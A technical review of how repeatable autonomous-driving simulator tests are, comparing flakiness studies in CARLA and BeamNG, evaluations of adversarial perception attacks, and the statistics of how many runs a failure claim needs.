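The same team had previously measured a lower rate. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) split the 25 routes of an official CARLA benchmark into 128 shorter ones and ran each ten times. They also used TransFuser++, with CARLA 0.9.10.1. Forty of the 128 scenarios (31.3%) were flaky, and 12 of those showed three or more behaviours.

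The routes and rules changed along with the CARLA version, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that CARLA became less repeatable. The earlier study checked eight rules but not minimum speed, which varied more than any other rule in the later one. Adding a rule can only raise the share of flaky scenarios. The results still give a reason to doubt that upgrading the simulator is enough to make runs repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend using the latest release and first running the short determinism tests that come with it, but they warn that these may not cover every scenario. Their 43.6% applies to version 0.9.15, so a tester with a later version needs a new measurement.

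In the flakiest scenario of the 2025 study, a software bug made the car drive straight through a street barrier in all ten runs. Its behaviour looked the same each time, but CARLA's collision count ranged from zero to five. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a fault in that version's collision sensor, which could register several collisions in a single frame.

Another scenario in the same study had genuinely different outcomes across runs. The ego vehicle and a red car met at a four-way stop. In one run they blocked each other. In another the ego vehicle crossed safely, in a third it hit the red car, and in a fourth it got stuck, then pushed forward and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers attribute these outcomes to slight differences in the vehicles' positions when they met.

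None of the 200 MetaDrive scenarios in the 2025 study was flaky. This is consistent with the later finding of 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000, because at a true rate of 0.3%, a sample of 200 would contain none 55% of the time. The researchers first had to fix how they ran the scenarios. The environment did not initialise properly when they ran several in sequence, as MetaDrive's guidelines suggested, so they reset it explicitly before each one.

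### Five set-ups in CARLA and BeamNG

The Ottawa team's experiment is older but covers more kinds of driving software. Amini and colleagues combined two simulators with four driving systems. In CARLA they tested Pylot, a modular ADS, and Transfuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++. They also tested CARLA's built-in driver, which steers with a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects a car's course using the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In BeamNG, which models how a car's body deforms, they tested the built-in driver in two set-ups, one in a small town with other traffic and the other alone on a single-lane road. The second set-up came from a testing competition.

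The researchers generated 1,000 random tests per set-up, or 100 for the slow Transfuser, and ran each test ten times. They used synchronous mode in both simulators. In CARLA they also fixed the seeds for traffic and traffic lights, and the type of every other vehicle. The 41,000 runs add up to 78 days of computing at the reported average durations.

A run failed a rule if the car left its lane unintentionally, came within half a metre of another vehicle, came within half a metre of a static object or the pavement, or ended more than a metre from its destination. Pedestrians stood still on the pavement and counted as static objects. The table gives the share of tests that were hard flaky, meaning that they passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others.

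| Set-up | Lane | Other vehicles | Static objects | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in PID driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, alone on a road | 0.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Amini and colleagues published their study in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2024. These rates come from the November 2023 preprint, which gives two ranges for the share of tests with noticeable soft flakiness (spread in the scores), 4% to 68% in one place and 4% to 98% in another. The detailed results support the second range. The 98% is for Transfuser's distance to its destination, and the highest value without Transfuser is 68%.

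The 98% figure makes the variation look more serious than it was. The researchers called a spread noticeable if it exceeded 5% of the largest spread for the same score in the same set-up. Transfuser's distances to the destination all lay in a very narrow range, so even tiny differences exceeded this threshold. None of the 100 tests reached the destination in some runs and missed it in others.

### What the changed runs looked like

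To check whether simulator glitches explained the flaky results, two of the researchers watched videos of all ten runs of 40 tests with a noticeable spread, half with CARLA's built-in driver and half with Pylot. They saw something physically impossible in only one test, where the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. Discarding runs with visible glitches would therefore leave most of these tests flaky.

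The remaining 39 tests showed physically possible behaviour, but 11 of them involved abnormal driving. In eight, the ego vehicle suddenly began to spin. In one it drove onto the pavement, and in two the other vehicles became unstable. All 11 involved the built-in driver, and Amini and colleagues attribute them to the simulator. They would still keep such runs, because an unstable controller can be a genuine fault. That makes sense if the tester is responsible for the controller. If the unstable vehicle is a background car and the ADS under test crashes into it, the collision is weak evidence against the ADS.

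The remaining 28 tests showed ordinary driving that differed from run to run, and most of them involved Pylot. In seven of the Pylot tests, the car hit other vehicles in some runs and missed them in others. In five, it stopped at a red light and in some runs did not start again when the light turned green. A tester watching a video of one such run could not tell that another run might end differently.

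### Counting the worst of ten runs

Developers often search for failures by generating many scenarios and keeping those with the worst scores. Amini and colleagues compared two versions of a simple random search, one that ran each test once and one that ran each test ten times and kept the lowest score. The ten-run version reported more failures in every case where either version found any, which is expected because each test had ten chances to fail.

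The hard-flaky counts provide a check on these failure counts. A test that fails at least once in ten runs is either hard flaky or fails every time, so subtracting the hard-flaky tests from all failing tests gives the number that always failed. Those tests should also fail in a single run. The following counts are per 1,000 tests.

| Set-up and rule | Failed at least once in ten runs | Hard flaky | Always failed (difference) | Failed in a single run |
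|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA built-in driver, static objects | 888 | 163 | 725 | 122 |
| CARLA built-in driver, other vehicles | 645 | 66 | 579 | 0 |
| CARLA Pylot, other vehicles | 66 | 64 | 2 | 19 |
| BeamNG with traffic, other vehicles | 744 | 744 | 0 | 712 |

The counts for CARLA's built-in driver cannot all be right. If 725 tests failed every time, a single run of each should have found at least 725 failures, not 122. The counts for this driver's other two rules have the same problem. A different failure threshold in one of the experiments would explain the discrepancy, but the preprint describes the thresholds as consistent.

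The BeamNG row is also doubtful. A hard-flaky test passes at least once in ten runs, so it fails at most nine times. Single runs of 744 such tests should produce no more than about 670 failures on average, but the preprint reports 712. This could happen if the first run of a test differed systematically from later ones, for example because the simulator had just started.

Pylot's numbers do fit together, and they are the most useful of the set. Running each test once produced 19 cases in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and running each test ten times produced 66. If both counts come from the same 1,000 tests, as the matching totals for other rules suggest, the hard-flaky rate of 6.4% means that 64 of those 66 tests, or 97%, were flaky, and only two failed every time. The 97% is the relevant figure for someone who has just found a failure, because the 6.4% is a share of all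 tests, most of which never failed.

### Predicting flakiness from one run

Because running every test ten times takes a lot of computing time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a test was flaky from its settings and the scores of a single run. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 85% for CARLA's built-in driver, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG with traffic. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tests labelled flaky that are flaky) and recall (the share of flaky tests that the classifier finds).

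The classifiers predict soft flakiness, meaning a noticeable spread in at least one score, rather than whether a test will switch between pass and fail. Soft flakiness was so common in two of the set-ups that labelling every test as flaky would have scored well. With CARLA's built-in driver, at least 65% of the tests were softly flaky, so this baseline would have an F1 of at least 78%. In BeamNG, its F1 would be at least 81%. The classifier for Pylot has the strongest result, because the baseline's F1 would be no more than 59% there.

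The preprint also gives an odd F1 score of 85% for CARLA's built-in driver, although the harmonic mean of its reported precision (89%) and recall (93%) is 91%. The researchers averaged over five subsets of the data, and an averaged F1 score can fall below both the average precision and the average recall if the subsets differ a lot. Otherwise the score is a misprint.

The researchers then used the classifiers to decide which tests to rerun in a random search. For Pylot, this took 3,631 runs, compared with 10,000 for running every test ten times and 7,391 for a simple rule that kept rerunning a test while its scores differed noticeably. The search found worse driving than a search with one run per test, but not quite as bad as one with ten runs per test. For BeamNG, using the classifiers took slightly more runs than the simple rule.

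Such a classifier is worth training only for a large test campaign, because it needs training data from tests that have already been run ten times, and the researchers expect each pair of simulator and ADS to need a new one. An adversarial pattern on a pedestrian's shirt changes how the ADS behaves, so a classifier trained on ordinary scenes could easily misjudge adversarial tests.

### Why the rates differ so much

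The clearest comparison in these experiments is between tests with and without traffic. With BeamNG's built-in driver, lane keeping was hard flaky in 66.9% of tests in the town with other vehicles and in 0.9% of tests where the driver was alone. Both sets of tests used the same simulator, driver and number of runs, but the road shape and exact lane measurement differed. Other vehicles react to the ego vehicle and to one another, so a small deviation can grow in many ways.

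A second study of driving alone in BeamNG found similarly low rates of flaky tests. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, presented SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts which tests are likely to fail so that developers can skip the rest. The tests used single flat roads in sunny weather, and the drivers knew the road's shape instead of detecting it with a camera. Between 1% and 5% of the tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. They removed these tests from their dataset, so it makes the simulator look more repeatable than it was in their experiments.

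The flakiness rates in the other studies also depend on what counts as a changed result. Of the same Transfuser tests, 40% were flaky on lane keeping and none on reaching the destination. Osikowicz and colleagues count any difference in the number of violations, so their 43.6% is a broader measure than any rate in the Ottawa study.

The effects of the driving system and the simulator are harder to separate. Amini and colleagues conclude that modular systems are less flaky than end-to-end ones, because Pylot had lower rates than Transfuser. They suggest Pylot's conventional controller smooths out its neural networks' errors. But the difference comes entirely from lane keeping. For distance to other vehicles, Transfuser's rate was 4% and Pylot's was 6.4%, though with only 100 Transfuser tests, that gap could easily be due to chance.

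They also conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, because the two built-in drivers had very different rates. However, those drivers are different programs, and BeamNG's does not react to traffic lights. The comparison shows that one combination of simulator and driver was less repeatable than another, but this is not enough to rank the simulators themselves.

All of these rates depend on the number of runs. We can count from the Ottawa data how many of the tests with a noticeable spread after ten runs already had one after fewer.

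| Runs | CARLA, built-in driver | CARLA, Pylot | BeamNG with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 44% | 71% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% | 86% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 93% |
| 9 | 95% | 96% | 99% |

Running each test twice would have missed more than half of the flaky tests in CARLA. The percentages reach 100 at ten runs because they are shares of the flaky tests found in ten runs. In CARLA, the percentage still rose by several points between the ninth and tenth runs, so ten runs probably missed some flaky tests too.

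The flaky rate also depends on how the researchers chose their scenarios. Most of the random Pylot tests were safe in all ten runs, so they were not flaky in the pass/fail sense. Adversarial testers look for scenes in which the ADS only just fails, so their tests could have a much higher flaky rate than random tests of the same software. A rate from an ordinary benchmark should therefore not be applied to adversarial tests.

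### A rule-based driver that repeated exactly

One result seems to contradict the finding that CARLA runs always diverge. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran a CARLA scenario called HardBrake three times with each of two drivers. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, drove at the same speed at every point of the route in all three runs (average standard deviation 0.00 m/s). Think2Drive, which learned to drive by trial and error in simulation, varied by an average of 3.02 m/s, or about 11 km/h.

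Both findings can be true because the studies compared different data. Osikowicz and colleagues compared everything the car sensed, including camera images and lidar data, and counted two runs as divergent if a single value differed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared only speeds, rounded to a hundredth of a metre per second. PDM-Lite works directly from the true positions of all objects, so differences in the images would not affect it. The images did differ in the Ottawa tests, where Amini and colleagues noticed that both CARLA and BeamNG added random noise to every camera frame. TransFuser++ drives from such images, so it is exposed to any variation in them.

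Think2Drive also receives its information straight from the simulator, so differing images cannot explain why it varied. It may choose its actions partly at random, or it may react strongly to tiny differences in the positions of other cars. The speed curves fit either explanation.

The PDM-Lite result also comes from only three runs on one route. That was enough to show that learned drivers make inconsistent teachers for other models, which was the researchers' aim, but it does not establish that rule-based drivers generally behave the same way across repeated runs in CARLA. A driver that deviated in one run out of five would still produce three matching runs about half the time. CARLA's built-in driver also follows fixed rules, yet in the Ottawa study it was hard flaky in 4% to 16% of tests, depending on the rule.

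A driver like PDM-Lite could still be useful as a control in perception tests. If it repeats a scenario exactly while the ADS under test does not, the simulator's traffic and physics are probably stable in that scenario, and the variation probably comes from the sensor data or the ADS. If both vary, the tester should check the simulator first.

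## How studies of adversarial perception failures repeat their runs

The Sheffield and Ottawa teams reran ordinary traffic scenes to measure variation. Researchers who build adversarial scenes mainly want to know whether a scene makes the car fail, and they usually repeat each scene less often. In five studies from 2025 and 2026, the number of runs per condition ranges from one to about fifty.

The pedestrians in *Dynamic Deception* wear a print meant to make the car detect a stop sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, test roadside pictures with the same purpose. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, place patterns on the road to stop or steer cars driven by entries to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition.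 *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) distorts the camera images directly. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, alter the output of perception without an attack, for example by deleting a car from the list of detected objects, and so measure what happens after perception fails.

| Study | Driving system and simulator | Runs per condition | Changed between runs | Result recorded |
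|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | Transfuser and Interfuser in CARLA | Apparently one | – | Driving score |
| Wong and colleagues | TCP, NEAT and Rails in CARLA | Three, for one test of TCP | Nothing stated | Unfinished route or lane violation |
| *Dynamic Deception* | SimLingo in CARLA | Ten | Nothing deliberate | Full stop for a supposed stop sign |
| Ma and colleagues | PASS platform with CARLA | Ten | Starting position | Stop |
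| Nascimento and colleagues | Simple rule-based controller in OpenDS | About 50, plus 8,695 without injected errors | Random sensor error | Collision; smallest distance |

### One drive per condition

Sahu and colleagues drove two end-to-end systems along a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They tested each system without interference and with 18 settings of blur, ghost objects or electromagnetic interference. They report one driving score for each setting, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for every violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. They also report whole-number collision counts and a single pass or fail for finishing on time, which is consistent with one drive per setting.

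The scores under electromagnetic interference follow no clear order:

| System and severity | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, low | 13 | 13 | 60 |
| Transfuser, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 |
| Transfuser, high | 0.3 | 100 | 22 |
| Interfuser, low | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interfuser, medium | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interfuser, high | 60 | 13 | 100 |

Transfuser scored a perfect 100 with severe interference in every fourth frame, but 22 with the same interference in every eleventh frame. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine settings with interference, but 74 without any, because it drove slowly and ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the coloured strips covered important parts of the image in some runs and unimportant parts in others. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern. A single collision with a vehicle lowers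 a perfect score to 60, so one chance collision is enough to explain many of these differences.

According to the paper's supplement, CARLA runs involve some randomness, which is a reason to concentrate on overall scores. But overall scores also vary, as they did in the five runs of one CARLA scenario described earlier. The paper reports a standard deviation for distance from the lane centre, but this measures the spread over the time steps of one drive, which a reader could easily mistake for the spread over repeated runs.

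Some effects are so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. With blur in every frame, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, and Interfuser completed only 9% of the route. The paper's claim that Interfuser's safety controller made it more resistant is less certain, because it depends on comparing scores that might each have been different on a second drive.

### Ten runs with one or two pedestrians

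*Dynamic Deception* has more controls than the other attack studies. The researchers removed the stop sign from a junction in CARLA and put one or two pedestrians in its place. The car ran SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret the camera image, so its text output shows whether it identified a stop sign. Of 27 available systems, SimLingo was the only one that stopped for real stop signs and otherwise drove on. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the car stopped completely and, as it stopped, SimLingo's output identified a stop sign, not a pedestrian.

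The pedestrians wore the adversarial print, a plain picture of the red camellia on which the print was based, or ordinary clothes. They either stood still or walked alongside the car. When there were two of them, each wore half of the picture, and further tests used only one of the halves. The researchers ran each combination ten times with identical settings. Two walking pedestrians produced the following numbers of full stops:

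| Clothing of the two walking pedestrians | Full stops in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Both halves of the adversarial print | 5 |
| Left half only | 3 |
| Right half only | 2 |
| Both halves of the plain flower | 3 |
| Left half of the flower only | 3 |
| Right half of the flower only | 2 |
| Ordinary clothes | 1 |

The arrangement of the scene clearly mattered. The car stopped in 19 of the 70 runs with two walking pedestrians, but never in the other 130 runs, which had only one pedestrian or two who stood still.

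The evidence that the adversarial print mattered is much weaker than the evidence that the number of pedestrians did. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both conditions had the same true rate. That probability is about 3% for five stops with two walking pedestrians against none with one pedestrian. It is 65% for five stops with the adversarial print against three with the plain flower, and 14% for five against one with ordinary clothes. Ten runs per condition were therefore too few to show that the print caused more stops than the plain flower, or even than ordinary clothes.

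The researchers give statistically significant odds ratios for SimLingo's reports. They give none for the car's stops, because the comparison with zero stops would require dividing by zero. With two walking pedestrians in the adversarial print, SimLingo reported a stop sign 22.3 times and a pedestrian 1.6 times per run on average. With one walking pedestrian, the averages were 11.4 and 4.2. The odds ratio is (22.3 / 1.6) / (11.4 / 4.2) = 5.1.

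The significance levels are consistent with a calculation that pools the reports from all ten runs and treats each as a separate observation. But consecutive camera images are not independent, so ten runs provide only ten independent observations per condition, however many images each run contains. The researchers conclude from their test results that ten repetitions were enough. This conclusion is overstated for the detection results and does not hold for the comparison between prints.

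The condition using the left half of the flower probably had eleven runs instead of ten. Its averages are 3.91 pedestrian reports and 17.09 stop-sign reports, which match 43/11 and 188/11. An average of whole numbers over ten runs can have only one decimal place. The extra run would make little difference to the result, but a table should have listed the number of valid runs in each condition.

### Random starting positions

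Ma and colleagues tested four roadside pictures in PASS, a platform for studying attacks on driving systems, and counted how often the car stopped. They ran each picture ten times, starting the car from a random position each time. The car stopped in all ten runs with the researchers' own picture and in none of the 30 runs with pictures made by earlier methods. The description of this test mentions no runs without a picture. The 30 runs partly serve as a control, because a car that tended to stop at this place regardless of the picture would probably have stopped in some of them.

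These runs vary the starting position, unlike the identical runs in *Dynamic Deception*, so they test robustness to that variation and don't measure how often the car would stop from a single starting position.

The difference matters most for intermediate results. Suppose the car had stopped in five of the ten runs. The picture might work every time from five of the positions and never from the others, or it might work half the time from every position. Running each position once more would help to tell whether position or chance decides the outcome. If position does, all ten results would be the same as before, whereas if chance does, only about five would match. The tester can repeat the positions only if the script saved them or the random seed that produced them.

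Ten stops out of ten are easier to interpret than a mixed result, since the picture must work most of the time from most of the starting positions. How widely the result applies depends on how far apart those positions were, and the description of the test doesn't include their range. If the car always started in the same lane a long way from the picture, it could have reached the same speed and line by the time the picture came into view. The ten runs would then have been nearly identical while the picture was visible. Logging the car's position and speed when the detector first responds would show how much the approach varied.

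### Why a detection error may not change the drive

Ma and colleagues pasted one of the earlier pictures in the PASS test, made with a method called SIB, into 1,000 still background images at different sizes and angles. YOLOv3, the detector it was designed for, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of cases, but the car never stopped for the picture in the driving test.

The researchers attribute this mainly to distance. In their outdoor tests with YOLOv3, the SIB picture worked only from about 15 metres, while their own worked from as far as 30 metres. A car braking gently from 40 km/h, at 3 m/s², needs about 21 metres to stop, so detection at 15 metres comes too late for a gentle stop, while 30 metres leaves enough room. The choice of detector also matters, because the SIB picture succeeded in at most about 20% of images with each of the seven other detectors tested.

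In *Dynamic Deception*, the number of false detections also poorly predicted whether the car would stop. When two pedestrians in the adversarial print stood still, SimLingo reported a stop sign 25.8 times per run, but the car never stopped. When they walked, it reported one 22.3 times per run, and the car stopped in half the runs. The researchers think that walking kept the print in view for longer, giving the car repeated cues to slow down before the junction. SimLingo also reported six stop signs per run when no pedestrians were present, perhaps because it had learned to associate junctions with stop signs.

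The adversarial print succeeded in 32.6% of test images on YOLOv5, the detector that the researchers used to develop it, compared with 0.7% for the plain flower. With SimLingo this advantage disappeared. For two walking pedestrians, the ratio of stop-sign reports to pedestrian reports was 13.9 in the adversarial print and 25.6 in the plain flower, though the second ratio is unstable because SimLingo reported fewer than one pedestrian per run. A success rate on one detector can therefore be misleading even about perception in another system.

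Wong and colleagues found another reason in the driving software. In TCP and NEAT, a neural network predicts a path, and a controller converts it into steering. If the path points too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a fixed rule makes the car steer towards the target instead. On a straight road, the researchers' pattern made TCP's network predict a left turn into the opposite lane, but the car drove straight. When they switched off the rule, the car left its lane. With the rule on, the car stayed in its lane even when they bypassed the network and entered a constant left turn by hand. They calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations on the CARLA map they used.

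NEAT resisted the pattern on a curve even without its rule. The researchers think its controller was responsible. But the same controller followed a constant turn entered by hand, so the pattern may have changed the predicted path too little or too briefly to affect the steering.

Switching off one component in this way can explain a result that repetition alone would only confirm. Ten more runs in which TCP drove straight on would not have revealed the rule. Repetition is still needed to find out how reliable the outcome is, but the paper reports repeated trials for only one test, in which a pattern on the straight road stopped TCP in all three trials. A random pattern did not stop the car, and neither did a version of the pattern that ignored the simulator's lighting. The researchers noticed that drives through the curve varied more than drives along the straight road, and when collecting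 images they recorded eight drives on the curve instead of five. Repeated tests would have been most informative on the curve, where the steering attack failed.

### About fifty runs per condition

The study by Nascimento and colleagues is much larger. A simulated car has to cross a street through a gap between five other cars, which have the right of way. Its controller predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of a gap. In every run, the controller receives the other cars' true positions plus a random sensor error. The researchers then add a larger error by deleting a car, inventing one, blocking part of the view, shifting positions or delaying the information.

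They tested 20 such errors, each at five probabilities and two durations, for a total of 200 conditions. They discarded and repeated any run in which the simulator crashed. This left 9,661 valid runs with the error module on, about 48 per condition, and 8,695 valid baseline runs with it off.

The large baseline was necessary because collisions were rare. The published regression figures imply that about 1.3% of baseline runs ended in a collision. At that rate, a condition with 48 runs would have no collisions more than half the time. The researchers therefore pooled conditions and compared groups of at least 450 runs. Missing a car altogether multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and delayed information by 1.8.

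In the pooled figures, the effect of a perception error also depends strongly on its details. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no measurable effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but no rotation to the left changed them significantly. Deleting or inventing the first or second car in the row raised the odds five- or sixfold, while doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. The researchers attribute this to the scenario, where a different starting position or speed would probably change which car mattered.

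A lower collision rate does not always mean better driving, because an error could prevent collisions by making the car wait indefinitely for a gap. The researchers recommend that future studies also report unsuccessful crossings. A study of missed pedestrians should likewise record both whether the car hit anyone and whether it reached its destination.

The error probability applies to every cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds for an *intermittent* error, but only once, at the start of the run, for a *permanent* error. At a probability of 1%, 99 out of 100 runs labelled as having a permanent error therefore contain no error. The study had about 970 such runs, of which only about ten can have included one. Its finding that a probability of 1% did not significantly change the odds of a collision is thus almost no evidence about how dangerous the error is once it happens.

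We can estimate how dangerous an active error is from the published figures. About 4.8% of runs in the permanent conditions ended in a collision, although the error was active in only about 18% of them. If the remaining runs had collisions at the baseline rate, about one in five runs with an active error ended in a collision. The paper recommends that future studies report how often each error was active. Reports of adversarial tests need the same information, because we learn nothing about the detector from a run in which the camera never captured the printed shirt clearly.

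More runs would not solve the problem with the study's other measure, the smallest distance to another car. This distance averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and about 1.6 metres less with the error module on, but the reduction was almost the same at every error probability. It was 1.62 metres at 1%, 1.52 metres at 25% and 1.77 metres at 50%. Permanent errors at 1% cannot explain a reduction this large, because they affect only one run in a hundred. Even if the distance in that run were zero, the average would fall by only 9 centimetres. Intermittent errors at 1% would have to account for nearly all of the difference, although they are active in only one cycle in a hundred.

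Something else probably differed between the baseline and the other runs. For example, switching on the module might have slowed the control loop, or conditions on the computer might have differed between the two sets of runs. The researchers attribute the whole reduction to perception errors. A better control would leave the module on with the error probability set to zero, and alternate these runs with the others. Such a difference is less likely to explain the collision results, because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the error probability, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

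### Searching for failures instead of repeating them

SimsV, the test generator presented in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeatedly changes the obstacles in a scene, runs the new version with Apollo and uses the result to choose further changes. It can favour scenes in which Apollo misses more obstacles, or scenes that activate parts of the neural networks that earlier scenes did not. The researchers then examined the scenes that ranked most dangerous.

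An adversarial search can find failures that nobody would have thought of, but failures from single runs are hard to interpret. Suppose one search tries 1,000 scenes that each have a 2% chance of failing, and another tries 1,000 scenes of which 20 always fail and the rest never do. Both will report about 20 failures. If the testers rerun each reported failure once, the first search will reproduce fewer than one on average, and the second will reproduce all 20. These reruns add only 2% to the computing time in this example, so there is little reason to leave them out.

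The testers also need to know how fast the simulator was running. Recording the activity of Apollo's neural networks takes so long that Apollo would drop sensor data at normal speed. SimsV's developers therefore slowed the simulator to one-fifth of real-time speed whenever they needed this measurement. This prevents the measurement from causing false failures, but it also gives the rest of Apollo more time to react, so a failure found at one speed may not recur at the other. If the two kinds of search ran at different speeds, any difference in their results would partly reflect the difference in speed.

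A replication of another test generator, MORLOT, shows how much such details can matter. MORLOT combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, with a search for several kinds of violation at once. In its original evaluation, it found more failures than random testing. In 2024, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison under the same settings but removed a confounding factor in how the original study measured collisions, and the advantage disappeared. When they changed the rewards and the learning algorithm, the new version did outperform random testing, so the basic idea was sound even though the original evidence for it was flawed. Repeating the original experiment with the same collision measurement would have reproduced the error.

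## What a given number of repetitions can show

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the claim. One valid collision proves that a scenario can end in a collision. Showing that collisions happen in more than half of runs takes at least six runs, and showing that they happen in fewer than one in a hundred takes several hundred.

These figures assume that the scenario's failure rate, p, is the same in every run and that no run affects another. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that both assumptions may not hold on real roads, for example when developers update the software or the surroundings change. In a simulator, they may not hold if modules slow down over a long session, as Apollo's did. Restarting the programs before each run makes the assumptions more plausible. A simple check is to compare the failure rates in the first and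 second halves of the runs.

### At least one failure in n runs

A scenario passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it fails at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate p | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.999 |

Suppose a tester has 1,000 scenarios that each fail 5% of the time. Running each one once produces about 50 failures. Running each one ten times and counting every scenario that fails at least once produces about 400, although the software is the same. This is why Amini and colleagues counted more failures when they kept the worst of ten runs.

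Worst-of-n counting is reasonable for finding scenarios that can fail at all, but two counts are comparable only if they use the same n. If a tester ran the scenes with an adversarial print ten times and the scenes without it once, a harmless print would seem to cause eight times as many failures. The smallest distance to a pedestrian over n runs has the same problem, since it can only shrink as n grows.

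The formula also gives the number of runs needed to find a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Exact limits on the failure rate

If a scenario fails in three runs out of three, the estimated failure rate is 100%, but the true rate could be much lower. A scenario with failure rate p fails all three runs with probability p³, which is about 2.5% when p = 0.29. The usual 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its lower limit is 0.29. For n failures in n runs, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), and for no failures in n runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

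When only some runs fail, say k of n, the lower limit is the failure probability p at which there would be a 2.5% chance of k or more failures. The upper limit is the p at which there would be a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson or exact interval.

| Failures / runs | 95% limits on p |
|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.69 to 1 |
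| 5 / 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 1 / 10 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| 0 / 10 | 0 to 0.31 |
| 0 / 30 | 0 to 0.12 |

Ten runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a car that hits the pedestrian three times in ten. Many textbooks give a "rule of three", which takes the failure rate to be below 3/n if there are no failures in n runs. Its limits are somewhat lower than those in the table because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side only.

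Turned round, the same formulas give the smallest number of runs that can support a claim:

| Claim about one scenario | Smallest result that supports it |
|---|---|
| It can fail | 1 failure |
| It fails more than half the time | 6 failures in 6 runs |
| It fails more than 90% of the time | 36 failures in 36 runs |
| It fails less than 10% of the time | 0 failures in 36 runs |
| It fails less than 1% of the time | 0 failures in 368 runs |

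A single exception raises the price. If one run passes, "more than half the time" needs eight failures in nine runs.

The formula most people learn first for a 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of runs. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. For three failures in three runs, it gives an interval from 1 to 1, as if the tester had proved that the scenario always fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results for language models, with 3 to 100 observations per data set. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results many times, also performed poorly.

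Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which for k failures in n runs is

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96√(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

The other interval is Bayesian. It initially assumes that every value of p is equally likely, then updates this with the results. For three failures in three runs, the lower limits are 0.44 (Wilson) and 0.40 (Bayesian), compared with 0.29 for the exact interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), a paper on testing robots, also criticizes exact limits for sometimes requiring more runs than necessary.

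For rare driving failures, the exact interval is still the safer choice. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rate evenly from between 0 and 1 in their simulations, so an interval with good average coverage can still have poor coverage near the ends. If a scenario fails 1.7% of the time, ten runs will include at least one failure about 16% of the time. The Wilson interval then starts at 1.8% or higher and misses the true rate. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software that learned by trial and error, uses exact limits for this reason and also requires independent runs with a constant failure rate.

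### Failures found by a search

Adversarial testers usually try many scenarios and look more closely at those that failed, rather than picking one in advance and measuring its failure rate. This selection changes what to expect from a rerun.

Suppose a search runs 1,000 scenarios once each. In 990 of them the car has a 2% chance of failing, and in the other ten it has a 90% chance.

| | p = 0.02 | p = 0.9 | Total |
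|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Fail in the search | 19.8 | 9.0 | 28.8 |
| Also fail in one rerun | 0.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
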